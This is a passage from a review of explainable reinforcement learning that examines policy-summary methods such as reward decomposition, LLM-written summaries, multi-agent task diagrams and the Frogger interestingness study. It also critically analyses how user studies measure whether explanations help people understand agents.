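Huber and colleagues also replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, to check whether the maps changed. The maps changed but reflected too little of the final layers, where the network turns what it has detected into a value for each action. They therefore barely distinguished between actions and were poorly suited to showing why Pac-Man went left instead of right.

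### Adding reward decomposition

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* replaced the maps with bar charts of the rewards the agent expected. The agent learns a separate action value for each type of reward c, then chooses the action with the highest total:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{c}Q_c(s,a)$$

Suppose a car expects 9 points if it changes lanes (6 for changing lanes, 2 for speed and 1 for keeping right) and 8 if it accelerates instead (1, 5 and 2). It changes lanes, and the bars show that it chose this because of the reward for changing lanes. Because the agent uses these numbers to choose its actions, they represent its decision more directly than a map produced afterwards. However, the designer has to split up the rewards before training.

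The paper reports one study of highway driving, with 127 participants after screening, and one of Pac-Man, with 159. Each study had four groups, which saw either important or randomly sampled states, with or without bars. Participants judged which of two rewards each agent prioritised, or whether it favoured neither.

The bars improved accuracy in both studies, whichever states people saw (p < 0.02 on the highway and p < 0.001 in Pac-Man). Once people had bars, showing important states rather than random ones made no significant difference overall, though it may have helped when an agent's preferences were close. For a car that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, the success rate was 55 per cent with bars and important states, 44 per cent with bars and random states, and at most 26 per cent without bars. The confidence intervals for the first two figures overlap, so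 this evidence is weak.

The effect of the bars is hard to isolate from these results, because people with bars saw still images while people without them saw short videos. This difference in format doesn't affect the results for choosing better states, because the study compared videos with videos and stills with stills.

The two papers address different questions, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether selection or added information matters more. When people have to work out what an agent values, a bar chart nearly gives them the answer, even for an ordinary state. The paper on bar charts suggests that the bars may have suited the task too well. To work out which agent plays better, people need to see how each one copes with events such as an approaching ghost, and added information can't show an event that the clips leave out. In both highway driving and Pac-Man, the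 bars improved people's accuracy, but people reported no more confidence or satisfaction than with important-state videos.

### Summaries written by language models

Videos leave viewers to work out the pattern for themselves. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, gave that job to a language model. They tested it on agents in small grid puzzles, such as finding a key and unlocking a door. Their method has four steps:

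1. A set of hand-written rules turns everything the agent observes and does into sentences.
2. The system records 50 episodes in this form, along with the reward so far at each time-step.
3. GPT-4 Turbo receives the whole record, a description of the task and a list of things to look for, such as recurring patterns, efficiency and inconsistent behaviour. It writes ten summaries.
4. The system converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the average, and selects the summary that is fifth closest to it. Admoni and colleagues found that the closest ones tended to be too general and the furthest too specific.

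The list in the third step serves as an interestingness criterion. It specifies what is worth reporting, but no formula determines how much weight the model gives each pattern.

Six graduate students with reinforcement learning experience wrote their own summaries after watching about two minutes of video per agent, with three students assigned to each agent. The model's summaries covered 81 per cent of the students' points, with half credit for partial matches. The students endorsed 82 per cent of the model's points on the same scale. They had received nearly the same list of things to look for as the model, which probably increased the overlap. They also judged the points from video rather than the full record, so they could have endorsed a plausible mistake.

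One of the published summaries, for example, describes an agent's behaviour "across 70 episodes", although the system recorded 50. The number may have come from the prompt, which gives 70 as the maximum number of time-steps in an episode. The same summary suggests that the agent has to move closer to distant objects to detect them, but this agent could see every cell in front of it, at any distance. The prompt included an instruction to work out the agent's field of vision and a warning that it might be limited.

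Admoni and colleagues then compared the text with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos in a study of 192 people. After watching two minutes of full episodes, participants rated the text higher on all eight questions, which covered qualities such as clarity, completeness and accuracy. About three-quarters preferred the text for understanding the agent's overall behaviour.

Results differed on the objective task, in which participants received either a text or a video summary and had to match it to one of three agents shown in 20-second clips. Accuracy did not differ significantly between text and video for any of the agents (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39), although participants were significantly more confident with the short-sighted agent's text summary than with its video. These accuracy results don't establish the claim in the paper's abstract that the text summaries "match or surpass" the videos, because the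 text was not significantly better and a lack of significant differences doesn't prove that the two are equally good.

Several participants liked the text because it gave reasons they couldn't see in the video, but those were also the statements they were least able to check. A misleading selection of clips still shows things the agent did, whereas text can describe something that never happened. Admoni and colleagues suggest pairing each pattern in the text with clips that demonstrate it. This would help people check claims about visible behaviour, but a few matching clips couldn't confirm that an agent "consistently" does something.

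### Checking textual explanations

A stricter check is to turn the text into rules and see whether they reproduce the agent's behaviour. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) does this for three standard control tasks and a simulation of mobile-phone antennas.

Terra and colleagues' system uses a language model only to turn the user's question, such as "When will you tilt the antenna up?", into a database search. The system then sorts each measurement into levels such as low, medium and high, groups similar situations, and keeps the conditions they have in common. It fills in a fixed template to write the answer. Terra and colleagues also tried three language models for writing the answer, but the models left out some of the information.

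To check the answers, the system collects the conditions for every action and gives each a weight. If a condition held 200 times and the agent tilted the antenna up in 150 of those cases, the condition's weight for that action is 0.75. For each recorded state, the system adds up the weights of the conditions that apply and predicts the action with the highest total. If no condition applies, it uses the nearest one. The explanation's faithfulness is measured as the proportion of states in which the predicted action matches the agent's.

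With six levels per measurement, the rules matched the agent in about 80 per cent of states on average, up from 75 per cent with two levels. However, the explanations had about 21 conditions instead of 15, and Terra and colleagues did not test whether people could follow explanations of that length. They also checked the rules on the same recordings used to produce them, so the rules could match the agent less often in new situations.

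They then let the rules control the task in place of the agent. In the antenna simulation, the agent earned 11.08 points per run. One set of rules matched 80 per cent of the agent's choices and earned 10.10, while a simpler set matched 70 per cent but earned 10.88. Rules can therefore earn a high reward without describing the agent accurately, so reward is a poor test of faithfulness.

This check works because the template produces conditions with exact thresholds. A sentence such as "the agent adapts well to its environment" has no equivalent rule. Checking a summary like those in *SySLLM* would mean separating the claims a program can test, such as the number of episodes or how often the agent turns towards the nearest key, from those it can't.

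### Summarising a team of agents

Summaries become harder to present when several agents work together. A viewer can't easily follow nine robots in one video, and nine separate summaries wouldn't show who helped whom. The order of events may also be unclear, because agents that act independently may have no shared clock.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises a team's run as a diagram of tasks. The algorithm goes through each agent's completed tasks in order. If a task is new, it adds a node for it, and if the task is already in the diagram, it adds the agent's name to that node. It then draws an arrow to the task from the agent's previous one. At the end, it removes any arrow that a longer path makes redundant.

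Suppose robot 1 clears some rubble and robot 2 puts out a fire, and then they rescue a victim together. The diagram has arrows from the rubble and the fire to the rescue, which is labelled with both robots' names. No arrow connects the rubble and the fire, because neither robot's record shows which came first. Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram includes every task from that run and preserves the order in which each agent did its tasks.

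They compared this method with separate graphs for each agent in a study where 20 people used both. Participants answered 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the new method and 3.1 with the separate graphs (p ≤ 0.01). They saw a table of who did what, a list of ordering rules, and the three most common plans with the likelihood of each, rather than the diagrams themselves. The study therefore can't separate the benefit of the diagram's structure from that of the clearer layout. Participants rated the new method higher only for completeness.

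The system also answers questions in text and marks which conditions are uncertain. For example, an answer might list one task that must come before another and a third that *may* need to. In a second study, 21 people predicted the agents' behaviour significantly better with these answers than with ones that left out the uncertain conditions and treated each agent separately. However, an explanation can contain too many uncertain conditions. In a warehouse with four agents and 19 tasks, it contained 153 conditions, all of them uncertain.

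For nine agents and seven tasks, the diagrams have an average of eight nodes, compared with 534 for the separate graphs. But each diagram covers one run, while the separate graphs covered 100. Boggess and colleagues suggest showing the most frequent diagram when a user wants to know what the team might do in future, but in the nine-agent test all 100 runs produced different diagrams, so none was the most frequent.

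## Which elements helped people judge agents in the Frogger study

Most of the user studies so far tested one selection rule against a simple alternative. In their 2020 Frogger study, Sequeira and Gervasio compared several interestingness elements, alone and in combination, to find out which clips help people judge what an agent can do, where it struggles and whether it needs adjusting.

### The game and the three agents

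In the full game, a player with three lives guides frogs one at a time across a road and a river to the lilypads. Getting two frogs there completes a level, and the cars and logs move faster on the next one. The player loses a life if the frog is hit by a car, falls into the river, or drifts off the screen on a log, or if the player uses up 100 moves without completing the level. The researchers stopped every game after 300 time-steps.

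The three agents differed in how far away they could see cars, the reward for drowning, and the action values they started with. The results in the table come from each agent's 2,000 test games.

| | Optimised | High-vision | Fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range for seeing cars to either side (pixels) | 60 | 140 | 60 |
| Range for seeing cars ahead or behind (pixels) | 40 | 120 | 40 |
| Reward for drowning | −200 | −200 | −10,000 |
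| Starting action values | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Mean level reached | 4.6 ± 0.7 | 2.0 ± 0.4 | 1.0 ± 0.0 |
| Lives lost in the river | 2,395 | 411 | 0 |
| Lives lost to cars | 1,051 | 888 | 3,604 |
| Lives lost by running out of moves | 14 | 3,027 | 2,396 |
| Lives lost per game | 1.73 | 2.16 | 3.00 |

Sequeira and Gervasio tuned the optimised agent by trial and error until it played very well. The high-vision agent simulates a machine with badly calibrated sensors. It can see a car more than three 40-pixel hops away, but its state records only the car's direction, not its distance, so a distant car looks the same as one about to hit the frog. This probably explains why it waited so long on the road that 70 per cent of its lost lives came from running out of moves.

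The fear-water agent simulates a badly chosen reward. The researchers also set its starting values to zero to make it less likely to reach a lilypad through exploration alone. Because both its reward and its starting values differ from the optimised agent's, the study can't show how much of its behaviour comes from the drowning penalty.

### What participants saw and answered

Eighty-two people took the survey online. They read the rules of Frogger and answered a five-question quiz. Sequeira and Gervasio excluded some responses based on the number of mistakes and kept data from 77 people.

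The study used 11 kinds of summary:

- six showed a single element: maxima, minima, certain executions, uncertain executions, frequent situations or infrequent situations
- three paired opposite extremes, such as frequent and infrequent situations
- one, called "all", contained one clip for each of the six elements
- one showed a single sequence from a local minimum to a local maximum

Each person saw six of the 11 kinds, so an average of 42 people saw each kind. For each kind, a page showed videos of the three agents side by side, and participants could replay them as often as they liked. Participants did not know that the agents were computer programs. The instructions called them "players" and said that they were different each time, although the same three agents appeared on every page.

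Participants answered the same questions about every set of videos:

- **Time:** in which of four regions does each player normally spend more time? The options were the river, the grass between the road and the river, the road, and the bottom row of grass.
- **Practice:** in which of these regions, if any, does each player need more practice?
- **Level:** how far do you agree that the player "is capable of reaching advanced levels"?
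- **Help:** how far do you agree that the player "needs help to be better at the game"?
- **Confidence:** how confident were you in your answers?

The last three used five-point scales. The instructions stressed that the questions were about how each player performs in general, not only in the clips.

### Scoring the answers

For the two questions about regions, Sequeira and Gervasio compared the percentage of participants who picked each region with the agent's record there. For time, the record was the share of the game that the agent spent in the region. For practice, it was the average number of deaths there, leaving out lives lost by running out of moves. They converted each set of four figures, x₁ to x₄, into a probability distribution of a type called a Boltzmann distribution, which in its basic form is:

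$$p_i=\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

They then compared participants' answers with the record using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the same 0-to-1 measure of mismatch that contradiction analysis uses.

The exponential makes the result depend heavily on the units. Suppose 60 per cent of participants pick the road and 50 per cent pick the river. If these figures are entered as 0.6 and 0.5, the road's probability is about 1.1 times the river's. If they are entered as 60 and 50, it is about 22,000 times the river's. If all the figures were between 0 and 1, the divergence could not exceed about 0.16. The published values reach 0.80, so the calculation must have magnified the differences considerably. A high divergence can therefore come from a fairly small difference in the percentages.

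For the level and help ratings, they compared the ratings with the agent's average level and the number of lives it lost per game. They rescaled everything to run from 0 to 1, then treated the ratings as one bell curve and the agent's results as another. The Hellinger distance between the curves measures how little they overlap, again from 0 for identical curves to 1 for no overlap. Nishiyama (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for the Hellinger Distance*, gives the formula for its square:

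$$H^2=1-\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_v\sigma_a}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_a^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_v-\mu_a)^2}{4(\sigma_v^2+\sigma_a^2)}\right)$$

Here μ_v and σ_v are the mean and standard deviation of the viewers' ratings, and μ_a and σ_a are those of the agent's results.

This distance depends on the spread of the curves as well as their averages. Suppose an agent's results average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.10. If viewers' ratings also average 0.5 but have a standard deviation of 0.25, the distance is 0.41. If another group's ratings average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the distance is only 0.34. The second group scores better despite its wrong average because its members disagree with one another about as much as the agent's results vary between games, and there is no reason why those two kinds of variation should match.

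The rescaling also equates the highest rating with the highest level in the data. Participants had no way to know this, since the instructions didn't define an advanced level.

Sequeira and Gervasio recognised that showing three agents together could affect how people rated each one, so they also compared the pattern of ratings across the agents with the pattern of the agents' actual results.

### Ranking the three agents

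The table shows the divergence between those patterns for six of the 11 kinds of summary. Lower numbers mean that participants compared the agents more accurately.

| Summary | Level | Help |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent only | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent only | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Frequent plus infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Certain only | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Sequence | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| All elements | 0.52 | 0.24 |

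Frequent and infrequent situations each worked for one question and failed on the other, but showing both types worked for both questions. This result is the clearest support for Sequeira and Gervasio's view that a summary should balance typical moments with unusual ones. They suggest that infrequent situations are useful because a proficient agent may deal with a rare challenge quickly, while a limited one may get stuck.

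Participants who saw frequent situations matched the agents' levels almost perfectly but did badly at judging which agent needed help. This is odd because the correct order for help is the reverse of the correct order for level. The optimised agent reached the highest level and lost the fewest lives, while the fear-water agent reached the lowest level and lost the most lives. Participants may have thought that the high-vision agent needed more help than the fear-water agent, perhaps by a small margin that the calculation magnified.

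The divergence of 0.92 for level means that some step must have stretched the differences between agents. If the researchers had only divided each agent's average rating by the total for all three, the divergence could not have exceeded about 0.28, even with the worst possible ratings. The table is therefore better evidence of which agents people rated highest than of how far their ratings were from the truth.

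People who saw only clips of certain executions, where the agent is sure what to do, ranked the agents about as well as people who saw frequent and infrequent situations together. This doesn't fit Sequeira and Gervasio's argument for balance, which implies that these clips should give a one-sided picture because they mostly show what an agent has learned well. Seeing an agent's best behaviour may be enough to rank it when the agents differ as much as these did.

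### Judging each agent separately

The Hellinger distances give a different picture. The table leaves out the fear-water agent, whose distances have a separate problem.

| Summary | Level, optimised | Level, high-vision | Help, optimised | Help, high-vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxima | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Minima | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Certain | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
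| Uncertain | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Frequent | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Infrequent | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| Maxima plus minima | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Certain plus uncertain | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Frequent plus infrequent | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| All elements | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Sequence | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that no single element suits every agent, and these results support that conclusion. Maxima gave the best result for the optimised agent's level and almost the worst for the high-vision agent's. Sequeira and Gervasio explain that clips of good moments made people overestimate the high-vision agent, while clips of hard moments made them underestimate the optimised one. Clips of infrequent situations had the opposite effect on how people judged the high-vision agent, because they showed it failing.

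The choice of summary had a large effect on the ratings. It accounted for roughly 32 to 40 per cent of the variation in the ranked ratings of these two agents, but only 7 per cent for the fear-water agent (p < 0.01 in every case). These tests show that different clips led people to different opinions, but not whether any particular clips made those opinions more accurate. They also assume that the answers are independent, although each person rated the same agents several times.

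Pairing opposite extremes improved judgments more on the help question than on the level question. On the help question, every pair did at least as well as the better of its two elements, for both agents. On the level question, each of the three pairs did better than one of its elements and worse than the other for the high-vision agent. Frequent situations alone had an average distance of 0.35 across the four columns, within the pairs' range of 0.33 to 0.36. The case for pairs is therefore reasonable but weaker than the ranking results suggest.

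Summaries of certain executions and of sequences were among the best for ranking the agents but had the highest average distances here, at 0.57 and 0.56. A viewer can rate every agent too highly and still put them in the right order. The order may be enough for choosing between agents, but deciding whether one agent is good enough requires an accurate view of that agent.

### Locating an agent's problems

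The location of the clips can also influence people's answers about how much time an agent spends in each region. For the high-vision agent, uncertain executions produced the most accurate answers, with a divergence of 0.04. Sequeira and Gervasio point out that these clips mostly took place on the road, where the agent spent much of its time. For the fear-water agent, minima did best (0.03), because the clips came from where the agent spent most of its time, the grass between the road and the river.

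Participants may have assumed that an agent spends its time wherever the clips take place. If so, they were right about these agents partly by luck. Participants answered questions about practice less accurately with the same clips of the fear-water agent than with any other summary (0.80), so the clips didn't give them a good general understanding of its behaviour.

Pairs of elements also gave inconsistent results on these questions. Averaged over the three agents, the summary that combined certain and uncertain executions had the lowest divergence of all 11 summaries on the time question (0.15) but the second highest on the practice question (0.44). The summary that combined frequent and infrequent situations had the lowest divergence on the practice question (0.16).

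The scoring of the practice question is also doubtful. The fear-water agent never drowned, so the official record attributed all its deaths to the road. A participant who noticed that it wouldn't enter the river and recommended practice there would have given sensible advice but moved the group's answers further from that record. Sequeira and Gervasio write that the agent's greatest difficulty was reaching the river. For the high-vision agent, the record left out the 70 per cent of lost lives that came from running out of moves. Low divergence on this question means that people identified where an agent died, which may not be where it most needed to improve.

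### One sequence or a mixture of everything

Sequeira and Gervasio were impressed by how much participants learned from a single sequence. They recommend sequences when the viewer has little time, and the ranking results support this. The sequences may have made the fear-water agent easy to identify, because only the other two agents' ended with the frog facing a lilypad.

But the similar endings could also explain why people overestimated the high-vision agent. Its sequence showed a successful crossing and none of the many attempts in which it ran out of moves. The framework also selected the longest available sequence for each agent, so a sequence could contain more behaviour than an ordinary clip. A fair test of a sequence's efficiency would compare videos of equal length.

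Participants were least confident in their answers when they saw the summary that mixed all six elements, and this summary also led to a poor ranking of the agents. Sequeira and Gervasio believe that the variety of moments confused people and that the many clips of rare or uncertain situations made the agents look worse than they were.

The mixture did better in other results. Its divergence was lower than that of both certain executions and sequences in all four columns of the Hellinger table. On the time question, its average divergence was 0.17, the second lowest of all. The mixture clearly made people less confident, but the evidence that it made them less accurate varies by question.

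Besides its variety, this summary differed from the others in having six clips, where most had four, and only one clip of each element. Labels distinguishing typical moments from rare ones might have removed much of the confusion, but the clips had none. Sequeira and Gervasio recommend describing what the highlights convey and adding figures for the agent's overall performance. Stating that the fear-water agent averages level 1 would have answered the level question without any video.

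### The fear-water distances

For the fear-water agent, the Hellinger distance for level was 0.99 with every summary. For help, it was 0.99 with ten of the eleven summaries and 0.98 with the other. Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that participants misjudged this agent whichever summary they saw, and suggest that its behaviour was too limited for any element to reveal anything distinctive.

The formula produces such distances even when viewers are right. The agent lost 6,000 lives in 2,000 games with three lives each, so it lost all three every time. Its level was 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.0. When σ_a is zero, the square root in the formula is also zero, so the distance is 1 whatever the viewers' average rating is, as long as their ratings vary.

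The published distances are slightly below 1, perhaps because the calculation replaced zero with a tiny number. If the average rating were exactly right, a distance of 0.99 would mean the ratings were spread about 5,000 times as widely as the agent's results. The distances are therefore not evidence that participants misjudged this agent or that one summary was better than another.

Participants may still have overestimated the agent. Its true results were at the bottom of the range, so any rating above the minimum was too generous. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that people imagined the player eventually crossing the river, since the survey asked about its usual performance. This is plausible, especially because participants didn't know they were watching a program, and a human player who understood the rules would probably try the river sooner or later. Comparing the average ratings with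 the agent's results would test this explanation better.

### Missing comparisons

The study had no group that watched random clips or complete games, so it can't show that any element was better than watching the agents play. This matters because the agents were easy to tell apart, with average levels of 4.6, 2.0 and 1.0. When Amir and Amir compared Pac-Man agents, random clips were enough to distinguish the weakest from the strongest. Frequent situations are the closest substitute for random clips, since random sampling also favours common states. But Sequeira and Gervasio chose the most common ones and kept the clips varied.

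The Frogger study also left out state importance, the criterion that earlier summaries used. It therefore provides no evidence that its elements work better than HIGHLIGHTS, although its video summaries build on that method.

The accuracy scores have no confidence intervals. With about 42 people per summary, small differences, such as between 0.06 and 0.09, could easily be due to chance. Sequeira and Gervasio say they chose the cut-offs for "low" and "high" divergence only to pick out relevant results.

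The Frogger study appears to have used one video per agent for each kind of summary. If so, one especially revealing clip could have determined how well an element did. More participants would not fix this, because they would see the same clip. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* reduced this risk by making several versions of its randomly sampled summaries, ten for highway driving and five for Pac-Man.

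The side-by-side display also makes the results less informative about how people judge a single agent. The high-vision agent might look weak beside the optimised agent but competent beside one that never crosses the river. Sequeira and Gervasio acknowledge that participants may have based their expectations on the best and worst play on the page. Participants also had their own ideas of how a normal person plays Frogger, and they wouldn't have similar expectations of an unfamiliar industrial robot.

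All the results come from one game with a small set of states and three agents, two of which the researchers deliberately impaired. Sequeira and Gervasio argue that the concepts behind the elements matter more than the task or learning algorithm. The concepts may well apply elsewhere, but which elements are most useful could change. For example, infrequent situations might be much more informative about an agent with rare but catastrophic failures.

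### Later studies

No one appears to have published a replication of the Frogger study, or a later study that uses human viewers to compare several of these elements. Sequeira and Gervasio tested their later toolkit for neural-network agents without participants. *I Don't Think So* describes the elements as additional importance criteria for HIGHLIGHTS, but its experiments compared DISAGREEMENTS with HIGHLIGHTS alone.

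Other researchers have compared selection by state importance with random sampling, one of the baselines missing from the Frogger study, in Pac-Man and highway driving. Those experiments did not test the Frogger study's certainty or transition-value elements, so they cannot confirm or contradict its findings about those elements.

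## How to test explanation choice with users

To compare selection rules, researchers need to give viewers a task with a known right answer. Most work on explainable AI includes no test with people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers that used terms related to explainability or interpretability, of which only 128 (0.7 per cent) included a human study. Their keyword filter may have missed some studies, and many of the papers may have had no reason to run one. User studies are more common in work on explaining reinforcement learning agents. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, cite a survey of 74 such papers, of which 16 included user studies.

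### Tasks and the criteria they test

Amir and colleagues propose objective measures of whether viewers can predict an agent's actions in situations they haven't seen, state its goals, spot its weaknesses, work with it effectively and tell which agent will perform better. They also recommend subjective measures of confidence and mental effort, and checking whether confident people are right more often.

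A selection rule that helps with one of these tasks may be useless for another. The table lists six tasks, with criteria that should work well for each.

| Task | What researchers check the answer against | Criteria that should help |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better agent | Average score over many runs | Disagreements between agents |
| Predict the next action | The action the agent takes | Observer models for everyday situations, state importance for dangerous ones |
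| Name the agent's goal | The rewards it received in training | Examples chosen for an inverse reinforcement learner, local maxima |
| Find a fault | A fault the researchers built in | Important states, infrequent situations, unexpected goals |
| Decide when to take over | Whether the agent fails if left alone | Critical states, uncertain executions |
| Correct the agent | Its performance after the correction | Local minima, contradictions |

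Amir and colleagues hypothesize two of these pairings: important states for finding weaknesses, and differences between agents for choosing an agent. The others follow from what each criterion measures, and researchers have tested few of them.

Asking users to pick the better agent is easy to score but reveals little about their understanding, because one clip of an accident can lead them to the right choice even if they have misunderstood everything else. Asking them to name an agent's goal is a more demanding test. Related tasks include judging which rewards an agent prioritises, as in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, and matching a summary to the right agent's video, as in the study by Admoni and colleagues.

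The choice of test questions can determine which explanation scores higher, even when the task stays the same. Suppose 95 per cent of an agent's decisions are routine and 5 per cent are critical. People who watch a summary of common states predict 80 per cent of the routine decisions correctly and 40 per cent of the critical ones. People who watch a summary of important states predict 70 and 90 per cent correctly. If situations appear in the test as often as the agent meets them, the summary of common states scores higher, by 78 per cent to 71. If half the questions concern critical decisions, the summary of important states scores higher, by 80 per cent to 60. Amir and colleagues suggest scoring important and common states separately, which would show both results.

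### The case for objective measures

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers rely too much on ratings of understanding or confidence. Ratings measure people's opinions of an explanation, not whether it helps them do anything. They may also depend on how the questions are worded and who takes part, which makes results hard to reproduce. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure actionability, an explanation's ability to change what people do.

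In a small game used to illustrate the proposed tasks, an agent controls a soldier who protects farmers from skeletons. A participant might predict the soldier's next action, which is easy to check but reveals little when a run contains thousands of actions. Picking the soldier's goal from a list covers the whole run, but researchers have to train a separate agent for each goal. Sub-goals, such as crossing the nearest bridge, cover more than one action but less than the whole run, though there is no agreed way to establish which sub-goal an agent has. Participants can also pick the change to the scene that would make the soldier act differently, such as moving a farmer three squares closer.

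For people who work alongside an agent, Gyevnar and Towers suggest measuring the team's score or counting conflicts, such as two teammates attempting the same job. A high score alone doesn't show that an explanation helped, since a good team may not need one.

Each task also limits which explanations it can test. An explanation that mentions the agent's next action gives away the answer to a question about that action. With video summaries, researchers can avoid this problem by asking about situations that don't appear in the clips.

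Gyevnar and Towers would keep ratings as a supplement. Ratings can show whether people would want to use an explanation and whether their confidence is justified. In Amir and Amir's Pac-Man experiments, it often wasn't. Someone who is confident and wrong may be worse off than someone given no explanation.

An objective task can still be the wrong way to test explanations. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and a simulated AI's explanations of whether the meals exceeded a given percentage of fat. Some explanations listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and others showed similar meals. Participants who had to predict the AI's answer trusted and preferred the explanations with similar meals, while those who had to judge the fat content themselves with the AI's help trusted and preferred the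 lists of ingredients. However, this second group recognised the AI's mistakes better when they saw similar meals.

Buçinca and colleagues argue that a prediction task forces people to study explanations they might otherwise ignore. They used a classifier rather than a reinforcement learning agent, but the same concern applies to summaries of an agent's behaviour. If users will have to decide when to take over from a self-driving car, researchers should ask them to make that decision in the study.

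### The risk of rewarding persuasion

Other researchers worry about relying on human judgement. In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations from persuasive ones and warns that optimising explanations for people could build human biases into them. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) extend this concern to reinforcement learning in *XRL-Bench*. They argue that because people favour simple explanations, too much human evaluation shifts attention from transparency to persuasiveness. They add that the results depend on the testers' skill and that studies with people are expensive.

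Xiong and colleagues' benchmark uses no human participants. One of its scores is computed by hiding the features that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the agent changes its action, as it should if those features mattered. They call only scores of this kind "objective" and count every test with people as subjective, even one where people predict the agent's actions and can be wrong.

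This classification obscures an important difference between ratings and prediction tasks. People can rate an explanation highly because it is convincing, whether or not it is true, but in a prediction task they score worse if a convincing explanation leads them to wrong answers. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when given misleading explanations as when given truthful ones. Asking them to predict what the model would do in the cases affected by its bias could have exposed the deception.

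But objective tasks only work if the questions cover the situations where the persuasive account is false. Suppose a frog drowns in one river crossing in 20, always when a log is moving fast, and its summary shows four successful crossings. If the test uses randomly chosen crossings, viewers who expect every crossing to succeed will be right about 95 per cent of the time. Only questions about fast logs will show that these viewers don't know when the frog fails.

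People can also make correct predictions for the wrong reasons. If the frog stops for anything red and most cars are red, a viewer who thinks it stops for cars will predict well until a blue car appears. A good test includes cases where plausible explanations of the behaviour lead to different predictions.

Scores computed without people can't show whether anyone has understood an explanation. They are also hard to apply to video summaries, which mislead by what they leave out. Asking users about the omitted situations directly tests whether a summary has misled them.

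### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues used goal prediction to compare four kinds of explanation. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One earned points for eating dots, another for eating power pills and ghosts, and another for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every time step it survived, so its best strategy was to die quickly.

The researchers recruited 100 people through Prolific, a crowdwork site. Each person answered four questions about each kind of explanation, giving 400 answers per kind. For each question, they saw a screen from the game with an explanation of an agent's decision there, picked one of the four goals, and rated their confidence. The researchers paired each of 20 screens with all four goals, so the screen alone gave no clue to the answer. Guesses would therefore be right about 25 per cent of the time, even for people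 who favoured one goal.

After each set of four questions, participants used a scale of 1 to 5 to rate their overall confidence, how easy it was to identify the goals, and how well they understood the explanations.

| Explanation | Correct | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expected over 40 time-steps | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
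| Text describing its next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Only the videos led to above-chance accuracy for every goal, ranging from 40.5 per cent for eating dots to 69.3 per cent for power pills and ghosts. The reward summaries helped people identify only the agent that tried to die. It was the only one with negative expected rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus signs, and 50.5 per cent of answers about it were correct. Accuracy on the other three goals averaged about 30 per cent.

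With the next-action descriptions, 46.5 per cent of answers were correct when the goal was survival. But people also chose survival about 33 per cent of the time when it was wrong, so much of this success came from a general preference for that option. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals.

Participants were often overconfident. They felt confident or very confident about 54 per cent of their answers, but only 38 per cent of those answers were right. Excluding the videos, only 29 per cent were right, which is close to guessing. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy for the videos, where accuracy rose from 31 per cent for "unconfident" answers to 60 per cent for "very confident" ones. For next-action descriptions, only 21 per cent of "very confident" answers were right.

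The ratings would have been a poor substitute for the test. People rated their understanding of the next-action descriptions and the videos almost equally, despite a 24-point gap in accuracy. They rated the reward summaries lowest, although these came second for accuracy. Within each method, Towers and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and ratings of ease or understanding. However, four questions per method give only a rough measure of each person's accuracy, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

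Towers and colleagues say they would now ask more questions per method, add attention checks and explain the methods more clearly, since some participants were confused. Their study also compared formats rather than rules for choosing which moments to show. The most successful format was the only one that showed the agent acting over time, so the result supports using video but doesn't establish which clips to show.

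### Helping people correct a robot

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, judged explanations by whether they helped people teach. Their robot learns from demonstrations to carry a mug of coffee across a table. It should keep the mug upright and close to the table, and stay away from a laptop and a person.

The robot asks about features that people treat inconsistently. People who are paying attention to the laptop tend to keep a similar distance from it each time, so a widely varying distance suggests that they forgot about it or don't care. The robot then names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations. This is in effect an interestingness criterion for features of the task instead of moments.

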